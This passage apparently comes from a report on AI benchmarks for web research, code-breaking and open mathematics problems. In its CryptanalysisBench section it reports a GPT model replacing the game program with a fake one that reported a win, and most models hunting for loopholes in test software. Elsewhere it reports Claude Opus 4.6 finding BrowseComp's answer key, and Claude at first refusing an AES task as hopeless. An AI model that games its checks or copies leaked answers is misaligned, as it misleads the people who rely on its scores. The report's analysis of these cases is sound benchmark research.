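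These results suggest that the test is saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them. The three models' scores on the full test range from 83.4% to 86.57%, a gap of about 40 questions. If 5% of the 1,266 questions are faulty, that is 63 questions, which is more than the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 206 questions when working alone, so faulty questions could account for almost a third of its failures. The real share is probably smaller, since some faulty questions still lead to the stored answer.

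The scores also depend on how long a system may search. When Anthropic raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 from one million tokens per question to ten million, accuracy improved noticeably, though only the hardest questions needed that many. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better with a higher limit. The models probably outperform the human annotators partly because they keep searching for longer, since few people would read millions of words to answer one question.

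### Searching or remembering

A model may also be able to answer a question without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools when given four tries at each. GPT-6.1 Sol, also without tools, answered 52.5% of the 80 questions in *CMASS* in a single try. It apparently needed the web for only about a third of the questions.

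A model that has read thousands of pages about television may guess the series from the clues, even if it has never seen the question, and then search for the name to confirm the guess. This strategy works because the question is designed so that an answer is easier to check than to find. It is a sensible way to answer, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the model can find something unfamiliar.

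*LiveBrowseComp* tested this by removing all the supporting documents from the fixed collection in *BrowseComp-Plus*. The models could still search, but they could no longer confirm a correct guess. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8%, far below its score without any tools. The paper concludes that models use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that finds no support for a guess has good reason to abandon it, and many of the remaining documents were there to mislead. Stronger evidence is that over half of the models' search queries started from information that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in a search result.

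The team then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Human solvers scored about the same on both tests, 31% on the new questions and 30% on BrowseComp. This contrast is good evidence that memory had raised the models' BrowseComp scores. As models train on more recent pages, they will be able to answer more of the new questions from memory, so the team will have to keep replacing the questions.

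### Harder successors

Other builders have tried to make these tests hard again by changing what a solver has to search. The table gives the best reported result for each test.

| Test | Questions | What the solver searches | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBrowseComp | 335 | The web, for recent facts | 43.2% |
| HyperBrowseComp | 423 | The web in 13 languages, including video and scanned pages | 31.68% |
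| K-BrowseComp, written by people | 300 | The Korean web | 45.67% |
| K-BrowseComp, written by a model | 100 | The Korean web | 26% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | A fixed copy of English Wikipedia | Correct page among the first 100 for 36.14% |

For *HyperBrowseComp*, native or highly proficient speakers wrote the questions in their own languages. One German question starts from a video of somebody playing a truck-driving game. The solver has to find the video, identify the real street that the game copies, notice a bank there, and look up a figure in the bank's report for 2010. To limit how much models could rely on memory, Aji and colleagues gave their 500 original questions to seven models without internet access and removed 77 that the models could answer.

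Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 31.68%. The choice of search tool made a large difference. When Aji and colleagues replaced the companies' own search with Exa, an outside service, Gemini's score fell to 22.22%, while that of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 19.15% to 26.71%. The low scores partly reflect the limit of 25 research steps in both set-ups, a much smaller budget than the ten million tokens available to Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp.

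On a sample of 30 questions, native speakers got 15 right and Gemini got 13, but they had only 8 correct answers in common. All five models, each using its own search tool, failed on the same 244 of the 423 questions. Some of those questions may be faulty and not just hard, since every model would be marked wrong on a question with an incorrect answer key.

*K-BrowseComp* also limited how much its solvers could search. GPT-5.5, with only ten searches per question, scored 45.67% on the questions that people had written, far below its 84.4% on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5, an earlier model, made about 22 searches per question on their version of BrowseComp. Because of the search limit, the drop in GPT-5.5's score doesn't measure how much harder the Korean material is.

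Lee and colleagues also asked whether a model could write inverted questions. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a web page and told it to choose a fact and write a question that leads to it. Each draft had to pass three filters:

1. The answer doesn't show up in a few direct searches.
2. A solver that has the source page can recover the answer from it.
3. Two models that can search, but don't have the page, both fail.

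Of 268 candidates, 100 passed. The second filter shows that the page supports the answer, but another page might support a different one. The third filter is more likely to keep questions with more than one supported answer, as is BrowseComp's own filter. The best score on these questions, 26%, may therefore understate what the models can do.

BrowseComp-Wikipedia tests only whether a system can retrieve a page that contains the evidence, not whether it answers the question. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) built it in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* from 232 BrowseComp questions answerable from English Wikipedia alone, and indexed 25,587,229 Wikipedia documents to search. Their system ranked a page with the evidence first for 9.70% of the questions and among the first 100 for 36.14%. Because the collection is fixed, later systems can search the same documents, whereas the live web changes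 between tests. A model that already knows the answer still has an advantage, because it can search for the answer by name and find the page immediately.

### Stored answers can be found

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material the model can look up. Tests of web search are especially exposed to contamination because the task is to look things up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak. A search may turn up pages about the test, the text the question was written from, or a page with both the question and its answer. For an inverted question, finding the original text is usually the intended solution. A page with both the question and its answer is a more serious leak, because the model only has to copy the answer.

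Yang and colleagues warn that BrowseComp's answers increasingly leak through papers, leaderboards and logs. Anthropic corrected two models' scores after improving its method for detecting leaks and other unintended solutions. It found three more cases for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found nine more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

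For the teams of agents, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions that the new method had flagged for each model. Opus solved 8 of its 11 without the leak, and Sonnet solved 5. So a leaked answer doesn't always change the result, and the known leaks changed these scores by less than a percentage point. However, the corrections cover only the leaks that Anthropic detected, and its first method had missed all of these.

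The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found BrowseComp's stored answer key during one test. BrowseComp tests how well a system finds obscure information, and the answer key is itself obscure information, so a system that is better at the task is also more likely to find the key.

A factoring test doesn't need to keep its answers, so the RSA company could have destroyed its primes after multiplying them. A marker who checked every clue from scratch wouldn't need a key for an inverted question either, and could also accept a second correct answer. But this takes much more work than comparing two names, and it introduces new errors. Zhao and colleagues reviewed GPT-5-mini's checks of five correct answers and found that the model had missed the supporting evidence for three requirements. A rule that every clue must have support could have rejected up to three of the five correct answers.

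Builders can also keep the answer key private so that solvers can't find it, but then outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Both audits of BrowseComp depended on having the stored answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compromised in *CMASS* by publishing the questions and answers but withholding the notes on which document supports each step. They use those notes to score the searches that other teams submit. A model that copies a leaked answer can still be correct, but it won't have retrieved the evidence.

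## Breaking ciphers as a test with an automatic referee

A code-breaking test does not need an answer key that exists before the test begins and could leak. The solver first writes a program that attacks a cipher. A referee then draws a new secret key at random and runs the program against it. Nobody can have published that key in advance, and guessing it is hopeless because a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

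Cryptographers define security through contests like this, which they call security games. Each game fixes what the attacker may ask for and what counts as winning:

- In a key-recovery game, the attacker chooses messages, receives their encrypted versions, and wins by naming the key.
- In a forgery game, the attacker wins by producing a message with a valid authentication tag that the referee never issued.
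- In a distinguishing game, the attacker submits two messages. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them, and asks which it was.
- In a collision game, the attacker looks for two inputs to which a hash function gives the same short fingerprint. This game needs no secret, because the referee can run the function on both inputs.

An automatic referee works well for codebreaking because it only has to check whether the program found the right key. The result counts whether it came from a deep mathematical idea or a lucky observation. Checking also takes little computation, since ciphers rely on the one-way functions described earlier.

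### Schoolbook ciphers and contest challenges

Early tests of language models used much simpler material. For *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encrypted 262 short invented texts with nine ciphers each, giving 2,358 questions. One cipher, ROT13, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Peter" becomes "Crgre". Another, the sixteenth-century Vigenère cipher, shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a secret keyword. The model sees three texts with their encrypted versions and must work out the rule and decrypt a new text.

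Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 45.14%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 40.59%. Claude decrypted 83% of the ROT13 texts but only 2% of the Vigenère ones. An answer counts as correct only if every character matches, and the texts average 134 characters. A model that got each character right 99% of the time would decrypt only about 26% of such texts perfectly. The scores therefore reflect both the ability to find a rule and the ability to apply it without error, as in the Tower of Hanoi. These ciphers also have little verification asymmetry, because with three worked examples a person can find even a Vigenère keyword by subtracting letters.

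Contest challenges are closer to modern code-breaking. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 150 of them from capture-the-flag competitions for security specialists. The solver usually gets the source code and output of an encryption program in which the organisers have deliberately left a weakness. The task is to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. In one example, the program encrypts the same message twice with RSA in a way that careful users avoid. Because a flag is readable text in a standard wrapper, solvers can usually tell when they have succeeded. Marking takes a single comparison with the correct flag.

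*AICrypto* also has 135 multiple-choice questions and 30 proofs, and the proofs were much harder to mark. Experts wrote a scoring guide and a reference solution for each proof. Two language models each scored every proof three times, and their average score correlated with the experts' marks at 0.90.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with a combined 234.8 out of 300, against 267.0 for human experts. The best models beat the experts on multiple choice and came close on proofs, but fell well behind on the contest challenges. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is out of date. To limit contamination, Wang and colleagues took 137 of the 150 challenges from 2023 or later. This is weak protection, because contestants often publish their solutions and the newest models came out two years after the oldest of those challenges.

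Deliberately weakening a cipher guarantees that a solution exists, much as planting a solution does for a logic formula. The solver can also infer that there is something to find, usually a single trick that someone has already thought of.

### Schemes that nobody weakened on purpose

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 191 schemes (ciphers, hash functions, digital signatures and similar tools) whose designers meant them to be secure. Of these, 183 come from four competitions that NIST, the US standards agency, ran to choose national standards. In these competitions, cryptographers propose designs and then spend years trying to break one another's. Nearly all the schemes in the test are candidates that lost.

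The team sorted the schemes into two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with published attacks that are fast enough to run. Tier 2 has 142 schemes. Four of these have known attacks that are too slow for Tier 1, and the team found no practical attack on the other 138. So for most of Tier 2, the team knows no answer and has only a program to check one. A failure on these schemes is hard to interpret, as with the Collatz puzzle, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they can never be sure whether Tier 2 is saturated.

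A task runs as follows:

1. The model gets a scheme's source code and a list of games that it may choose from. It works in an isolated environment.
2. The referee runs in a separate environment, holds all the secrets, and answers only the requests that the game allows.
3. The model has two hours to study the code, try things out on the referee, and write an attack program that needs no further help.
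4. The referee draws new secrets and runs the program, which has another two hours to win.

A program that simply repeats a key found during practice will fail, because the key has changed.

Distinguishing games need an extra rule, since a guesser wins half of them. The referee plays 20 games and requires at least 17 wins. A guesser can win exactly 17 in 1,140 ways, which is the number of ways to choose the three games to lose. There are 190 ways to win 18, 20 ways to win 19, and one way to win all 20. Together these make 1,351 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of wins and losses, so a guesser passes with probability

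1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13%.

Each model attempts every task in two separate runs and needs only one success, which raises the chance of a false accept to about 0.26%.

The same rule also rejects some attacks that work. Cryptographers would regard a scheme as broken if an attack could pick the right message 60% of the time, but such an attack wins 17 or more games out of 20 only 1.6% of the time. An attack that is right 90% of the time passes in 87% of cases. To accept the weaker attack reliably while still rejecting guessers, the referee would have to run several hundred games, each of which takes computing time.

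Models can also attack the referee. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and substituted a fake one that reported a win, which the verifier accepted. The verifier now checks that the game in progress at the end is the one it started. When they had time left on full-strength schemes, most of the models still looked for loopholes in the test software. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which tested real attacks and then conceded. The instructions may encourage the search for loopholes because they tell the model that every scheme can be broken efficiently, which nobody knows to be true for most of Tier 2.

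### Scores by tier

The team tested each Tier 2 scheme at full strength and in scaled-down variants, deliberately weakened to three levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of schemes each model broke.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy variant | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
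| Tier 2, medium variant | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard variant | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave the team access to Mythos 5. The team couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the tasks, as content filters did in *EnigmaForge*.

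Progress on Tier 1 has been quick. Among older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 schemes, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Opus 4.6 broke 30, compared with 42 for Mythos 5.

On Tier 1, models usually found the right weakness but ran out of time to turn it into a working program. When the team gave Mythos 5 16 hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes. One of the additional five was SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of its competition before researchers broke it. Mythos 5 took almost nine hours to break it. On Tier 2, the longer limit turned 57 failures into successes, and in about 49 of these the shorter run had already found the weakness. So the two-hour scores measure speed at writing attack software as well as skill at cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in ciphers.

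### Four reasons for a win

A score of 8.9% at full strength suggests that Mythos 5 can break about one in eleven serious designs. To check this, the team read the records of the successful attacks and found four reasons they succeeded.

The design of SpoC, a lightweight encryption scheme, mishandles empty messages in a way that exposes the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this flaw independently, and each needed only two requests to the referee. Earlier published attacks had worked only on weakened versions of the scheme or had required large amounts of data. Mythos 5 also broke KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key. Its designers had left out a standard but slow safeguard and included a proof that they didn't need it. The attack revealed an error in the proof that apparently nobody had noticed before.

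A scheme's specification may leave out something that matters for security, so a programmer can follow it faithfully and still produce an insecure program. For example, the specification of LIMA doesn't require programs to reject a second way of writing the same encrypted message, and all five models exploited this.

**A bug in the code** can make the designers' program depart from a sound specification. For example, the program for the hash function Twister skips parts of the message, so different messages can get the same fingerprint.

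Scaling down a scheme to weaken it sometimes creates a flaw that the original doesn't have. For example, one shortened version of Twister ignored the end of each block of input, a flaw unrelated to the strength of the original design.

The five models together broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Two of these had design flaws, two had gaps in the specification, and ten had bugs in the code. The next table applies the distinction to each model, with the percentages above converted into numbers of schemes.

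| Model | Schemes broken at full strength | Of these, through a design flaw | Hard variants broken | Of these, through cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 0 | 10 | about 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 1 | 11 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 0 | 12 | about 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 | 2 | 24 | about 8 |

If only design flaws count, Mythos 5's full-strength score falls from 8.9% to 1.5%. GPT-5.5, which ranks above Sonnet 5 on the headline score, drops to zero, while Sonnet 5 keeps one success. These numbers are too small to show that Sonnet 5 is the better cryptanalyst, but they do show that the headline ranking at full strength is a poor guide to which model is better. On the hard variants, the same change widens Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 from 2:1 to about 8:1. A single bug may also produce a win at every level, because weakening a scheme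 doesn't usually fix its code.

The referee was correct in all of these cases, since each attack did defeat the supplied program. But a user of the benchmark mostly wants to know whether a model can find flaws in designs, and the referee doesn't distinguish a flawed design from a flawed program. Telling them apart requires reading the records, which is much slower than running a game. Fluri and colleagues chose not to repair the supplied programs because correcting and rechecking so many would take too long, and the repaired versions would differ from what cryptographers had published and examined.

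The distinction matters less on Tier 1, where about 78% of each model's wins came from real weaknesses in the schemes, and more when models get extra time. Given 16 hours, Mythos 5 broke nine more schemes at full strength, mostly through bugs.

### Why weakening a cipher gives uneven steps

Cryptographers often study weakened ciphers to measure progress on ones they can't yet break. Many ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, and removing rounds makes them weaker. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, has ten rounds in its 128-bit version. The table lists the best attacks that Fluri and colleagues cite on versions with fewer rounds, with the approximate number of steps each attack needs and how long it would take at a billion steps per second.

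| Rounds of AES | Steps in the attack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2¹⁶ | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 2⁴⁰ | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 trillion years |

No number of rounds gives a builder a task that takes a strong solver about a day, because six rounds can be broken too quickly and seven would take far too long.

Other schemes have no rounds to remove, or have several settings that affect one another. For most of these, the team asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read the specification and propose three variants: an easy one that should take 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰ steps to break, a medium one that should take 2⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁰, and a hard one that should take 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁰. These estimates are hard to confirm because cryptanalysts don't know how many steps the best attack would take.

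The results suggest that many of the estimates are wrong. Each model had eight processor cores, which could run about 2⁴⁶ steps in two hours at a billion steps per second per core. That is at least 20,000 times too few to break a hard variant whose labelled difficulty is accurate. Yet every model broke at least ten hard variants. Bugs and scaling artefacts explain most of these successes. In the rest, the models attacked the weakened scheme itself, so either the estimate was too high or the model found a better attack than the estimate assumed. For FSB, a hash function, the estimate looks too high, because most of the models broke all three variants with a standard method for finding collisions.

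Success on a weakened scheme also may not carry over to the original. The models used textbook methods that work because the numbers are small or there are few rounds, and most of those methods are useless against the full-strength schemes. The weakened schemes still separate strong models from weak ones, but a rising score on them doesn't show how close a model is to breaking the originals.

### AIMer as a check on recall

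Fresh keys stop a model from copying an answer, but it can still remember an attack, and almost every Tier 1 attack was published years ago. When Claude models were given FEAL-4, a cipher that students learn to break, they immediately named the classic attack. The instructions told models to work from first principles and not to recall known attacks. This makes recall harder to detect, because a model that follows the instructions may present a remembered attack as a new discovery. In one record, Mythos 5 noted that a scheme had known attacks but that it had to work without them.

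The team therefore included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an efficient attack on its central component in May 2026, and all of the models' disclosed training cutoffs are in January 2026 or earlier. The attack applies when someone uses one secret with many different public starting values. Each value gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the task is harder with fewer values. The team gave five versions of the task to six models, including the older Claude Opus 4.7.

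| Public values available | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| About 256 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 150 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

The published paper contains a simple algebraic attack, which needs about 109 values, and a more sophisticated one, which needs as few as 11. No model used the sophisticated attack, even with 150 or more values, where it is also the fastest. All the successful models used versions of the simple attack. The two winners, with 150 and 25 values, improved it with a trick that isn't in the paper and reduces the requirement to about 24 values.

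This is good evidence that the models hadn't seen the paper and could work out a real attack without it. The individual results are less reliable. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 values but failed with 256, although an attacker with 256 can ignore the extra ones, so their failures must come from choices made during a particular run, such as handing the equations to a general mathematics package that ran out of memory. We also learn little from failures with 11 values, because even the published attack takes about 33 hours with that many, far longer than the models had.

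AIMer can't show how much the models remembered about the other 48 schemes. To test how much that knowledge would help, the team gave three models a published description of the attack on each Tier 1 scheme. Opus 4.8 rose from 36 successes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The descriptions mainly pointed Opus 4.8 towards an easier game than the one it had been trying to win. The models often didn't open the file with the description, so some of the increase may be chance. In one case the description hurt Sonnet 5, which followed the long published attack and ran out of time, although it had earlier found a forgery that took seconds.

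If remembering an attack helps only a little, Tier 1 scores are still evidence that a model can carry one out, but weaker evidence that it can discover one. Measuring discovery requires schemes whose attacks are newer than the models' training data, and each such scheme is useful for only a few months.

### Hardness estimates that no longer hold

A cipher test depends on an estimate of how hard each cipher is to break, and AI systems have begun to change those estimates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports two new attacks by Claude Mythos Preview.

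One attack is on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard because it should resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of around $100,000. The attack roughly halves the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. On the scale used in *CryptanalysisBench*, that version would have moved from the hard range to the easy one. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

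The other attack, on AES with seven of its ten rounds, is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of the same type. At first Claude wouldn't work on the problem, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks. It found the central idea after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. Like the earlier attack, the new one assumes that the attacker can obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody will ever run it.

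A referee that runs attacks would give both the old and the new AES attack a score of zero. People had to check the new one by reading the argument. According to Anthropic, Mythos took a week to find the attack, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish, as does a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The researchers can pick a random key and see whether the program recovers it within a few hours. Attacks that are fast enough to run therefore have a large verification asymmetry, while an attack that exists only on paper can take longer to check than to find. Fluri and colleagues suggest stating security games in a formal language, so that a computer could check a proof that an attack works without running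 the attack.

Neither result affects a system in use, but later findings do. On 2 December 2026, three US government cybersecurity bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program won't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

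NIST (2026) remains confident in the new standards but has called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their security projections in light of what AI can now do. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quotes specialists who see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. That is compatible with the companies' statement, since a weakness can greatly reduce the work an attack requires and still leave the attack impractical.

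The companies are withholding their methods, and their statement doesn't name the affected ciphers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance tells operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. But the agency listed those methods because the government hasn't approved them for such networks, so a listed method doesn't necessarily have one of the new weaknesses.

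This secrecy creates a problem for test builders. "No known practical attack" has always meant no published one, and builders could assume that the published record was nearly complete. Now at least two companies know of unpublished weaknesses, and their newest models may be able to find them again. If one of these models breaks a cipher that a builder included as unbreakable, the builder will have to work out whether the model found a bug in the test or a weakness that its developer already knew about.

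## Unsolved mathematics with a program that can recognise a solution

For most of the full-strength schemes in *CryptanalysisBench*, the builders knew of no attack and had only a program that could recognise one. An unsolved mathematics problem can also be a test question if a program can check the answer. One of the clearest examples was the Hadamard matrix of order 668.

A Hadamard matrix of order n is an n × n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) make one of order 4. A program checks each pair of rows by multiplying them entry by entry and checking that the products add up to zero.

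A grid with 668 rows has 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows. Checking each pair takes 668 multiplications, or about 149 million in total, which a laptop can do in under a second. But the grid has 668² = 446,224 entries, so there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ candidates, a number with 134,327 digits. If a coin toss decides every entry, any given pair of rows balances about 3% of the time, and a solution needs all 222,778 pairs to balance.

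A conjecture from 1893 holds that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Until August 2026, 668 was the smallest such order for which no one had found a matrix. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* lists only three other unsolved orders up to 1208. None of the classical constructions works for 668. One gives matrices whose order is a power of 2. Another requires one less than the order to be a prime or a power of a prime, but 667 is 23 × 29. A third requires the same of one less than half the order, but 333 is 9 × 37.

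Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then posted the matrix on X, along with matrices for every other missing order up to 2000. Alpöge described the work as weekend fun with two other people and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, recalls checking the post on a phone with 20 lines of AI-written Python. No further proof was necessary, because checking a matrix directly is enough to prove that it is a Hadamard matrix.

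Nechita objected that the post gave no method, so other mathematicians had nothing to reuse or generalise. Nechita guesses that a program kept improving some measure of how close a grid was to being a Hadamard matrix. If so, the problem offered a continuous reward, which factoring lacks, because a program can count how many pairs of rows already balance.

The check also can't show who had the ideas. The matrix was one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. On 12 August Epoch AI marked it as solved by AI, but only provisionally, in case the team later reported that people had supplied the core ideas. Another problem was to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular group of symmetries, called M23. Epoch AI had marked that one as solved by humans on 11 August, although the team had also used AI, and one member said that nobody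 could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch AI added a label, "human + AI", for problems that people solved by actively directing an AI and would probably not have solved without it. It suggests that anyone who needs a two-way split should count these as AI solutions.

### Fifty problems with custom verifiers

The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians decides which are notable enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

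| Tier | Who would care about a solution |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the field would be happy to produce results like it regularly |
| Major Advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know |

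Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others run specialised mathematical software. Epoch AI gives each model four attempts per problem, with a million tokens per attempt, and lets it write code and search the web. An answer counts only after the verifier accepts it and a mathematician confirms it. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores because it retires each problem once it is solved, since a later model might copy the solution.

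The first problem AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, two users got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and three other models could solve the problem at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. It had already removed another problem with an AI-generated solution for a similar reason.

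Both decisions may be right, and a conjecture from 2019 does fail the ten-year test. But a problem tends to look less important once someone has solved it easily. If a builder makes the entry criteria stricter only after seeing the solutions, the remaining list will make AI look weaker than it is.

Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems, or 5 to 20, have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect solver might solve only 30. As with the Collatz puzzle, no program can check the claim that the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI excluded problems that mathematicians generally believe to be impossible, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. That was a sound decision, since Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Epoch AI kept problems on which opinion was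 divided or uncertain if they were important enough.

### Does the Poincaré disproof solve the Poincaré problem?

One problem in the Breakthrough tier is to find a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces can match continuously, meaning each can be stretched into the other, without matching smoothly. The conjecture was that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

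The benchmark problem, set out in Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*, is more specific and follows a strategy that Manolescu and Piccirillo proposed in 2023. A knot is a closed loop in space, and it is "slice" if it forms the edge of a smooth disc in a four-dimensional ball. An operation called 0-surgery turns each knot into a three-dimensional space. If the conjecture were true, any knot that 0-surgery turns into the same space as a slice knot would also have to be slice. The solver therefore has to find two knots that give the same space, only one of which is slice.

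The verifier checks three things:

1. A sequence of diagrams leads from one knot to the other, and every step is a move that preserves the 0-surgery.
2. Another sequence shows that one knot is slice. It may add loops and attach bands, and it must end with separate, unknotted loops. The loops added, minus the bands, plus the loops at the end must equal 1, which is true of a disc. For example, one band that splits the knot into two loose loops gives 0 − 1 + 2 = 1.
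3. A program called KnotJob computes several quantities for the other knot. All of them are zero for a slice knot, so any other value shows that the knot isn't slice.

The December result doesn't solve this problem as posed, because a proof that exotic spheres exist doesn't supply a pair of knots, and an exotic sphere doesn't have to come from such a pair. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the computer-checked proof uses a different technique, a nonabelian monopole count, to show that one constructed space can't match the ordinary sphere smoothly.

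The disproof makes the problem a little more promising, because no suitable pair could exist if the conjecture were true. This particular strategy may still not produce a counterexample, which was Epoch AI's other doubt. A solution would still be a new construction, but it would matter less now because mathematicians already know the conclusion that put the problem in the Breakthrough tier.

The verifier could also reject a correct answer, because it rejects any pair that KnotJob hasn't finished processing within 30 minutes. KnotJob can take a thousand times longer on one diagram of a knot than on another with the same number of crossings. Epoch AI therefore lets the model run KnotJob itself and warns it to simplify the diagram before submitting. This should prevent some false rejections, but a correct pair of very complicated knots could still be impossible to check.

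### HorizonMath's three kinds of problem

Epoch AI keeps its verifiers private and sells access to them. So far OpenAI is the only buyer. HorizonMath publishes everything, including its checking programs. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected its 113 problems from the research literature, using AI agents to make a long list and human experts to cut it down. The problems fall into three classes:

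| Class | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed forms | A formula for an integral from physics, about 1.77425 | The formula's value matches the integral's to 20 digits |
| Better bounds | Seven rows of numbers with no repeated differences | The answer beats the published record |
| New objects | Three 10 × 10 Latin squares, each pair orthogonal | The squares meet every condition |

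In the example of a better bound, a solution consists of seven rows of six whole numbers, with each row starting at 0 and increasing. The difference between any two numbers in a row must not occur again in that row or any other, and the largest number should be as small as possible. Each row contains 15 differences, so the seven rows need 105 distinct ones, and the largest number can't be below 105. The published record is 112, and a solution must have a largest number of 111 or less. If 112 is the best possible, the problem has no solution.

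A Latin square of order 10 is a grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 possible pairs of symbols. Nobody knows whether there are three such squares, every pair of which is orthogonal, yet Wang and colleagues put this question in the easiest of their three levels of unsolved problems, which is for those likely to be solved by known techniques or by AI in the near future. They acknowledge that the levels are their own judgements.

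The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems, or 11.5%. Seven of these were among the ten problems with known answers that the benchmark includes for calibration. The model solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, or about 6%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved three of those six. Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol in its two set-ups, no model solved any unsolved problem.

Domain experts have verified all six results. Two improve published bounds: one concerns the area that a set of thin triangles must cover, and the other concerns Ramsey numbers, which say how large a network must be before a certain pattern is unavoidable. The other four are closed forms. For the integral in the table, GPT-5.4 Pro found

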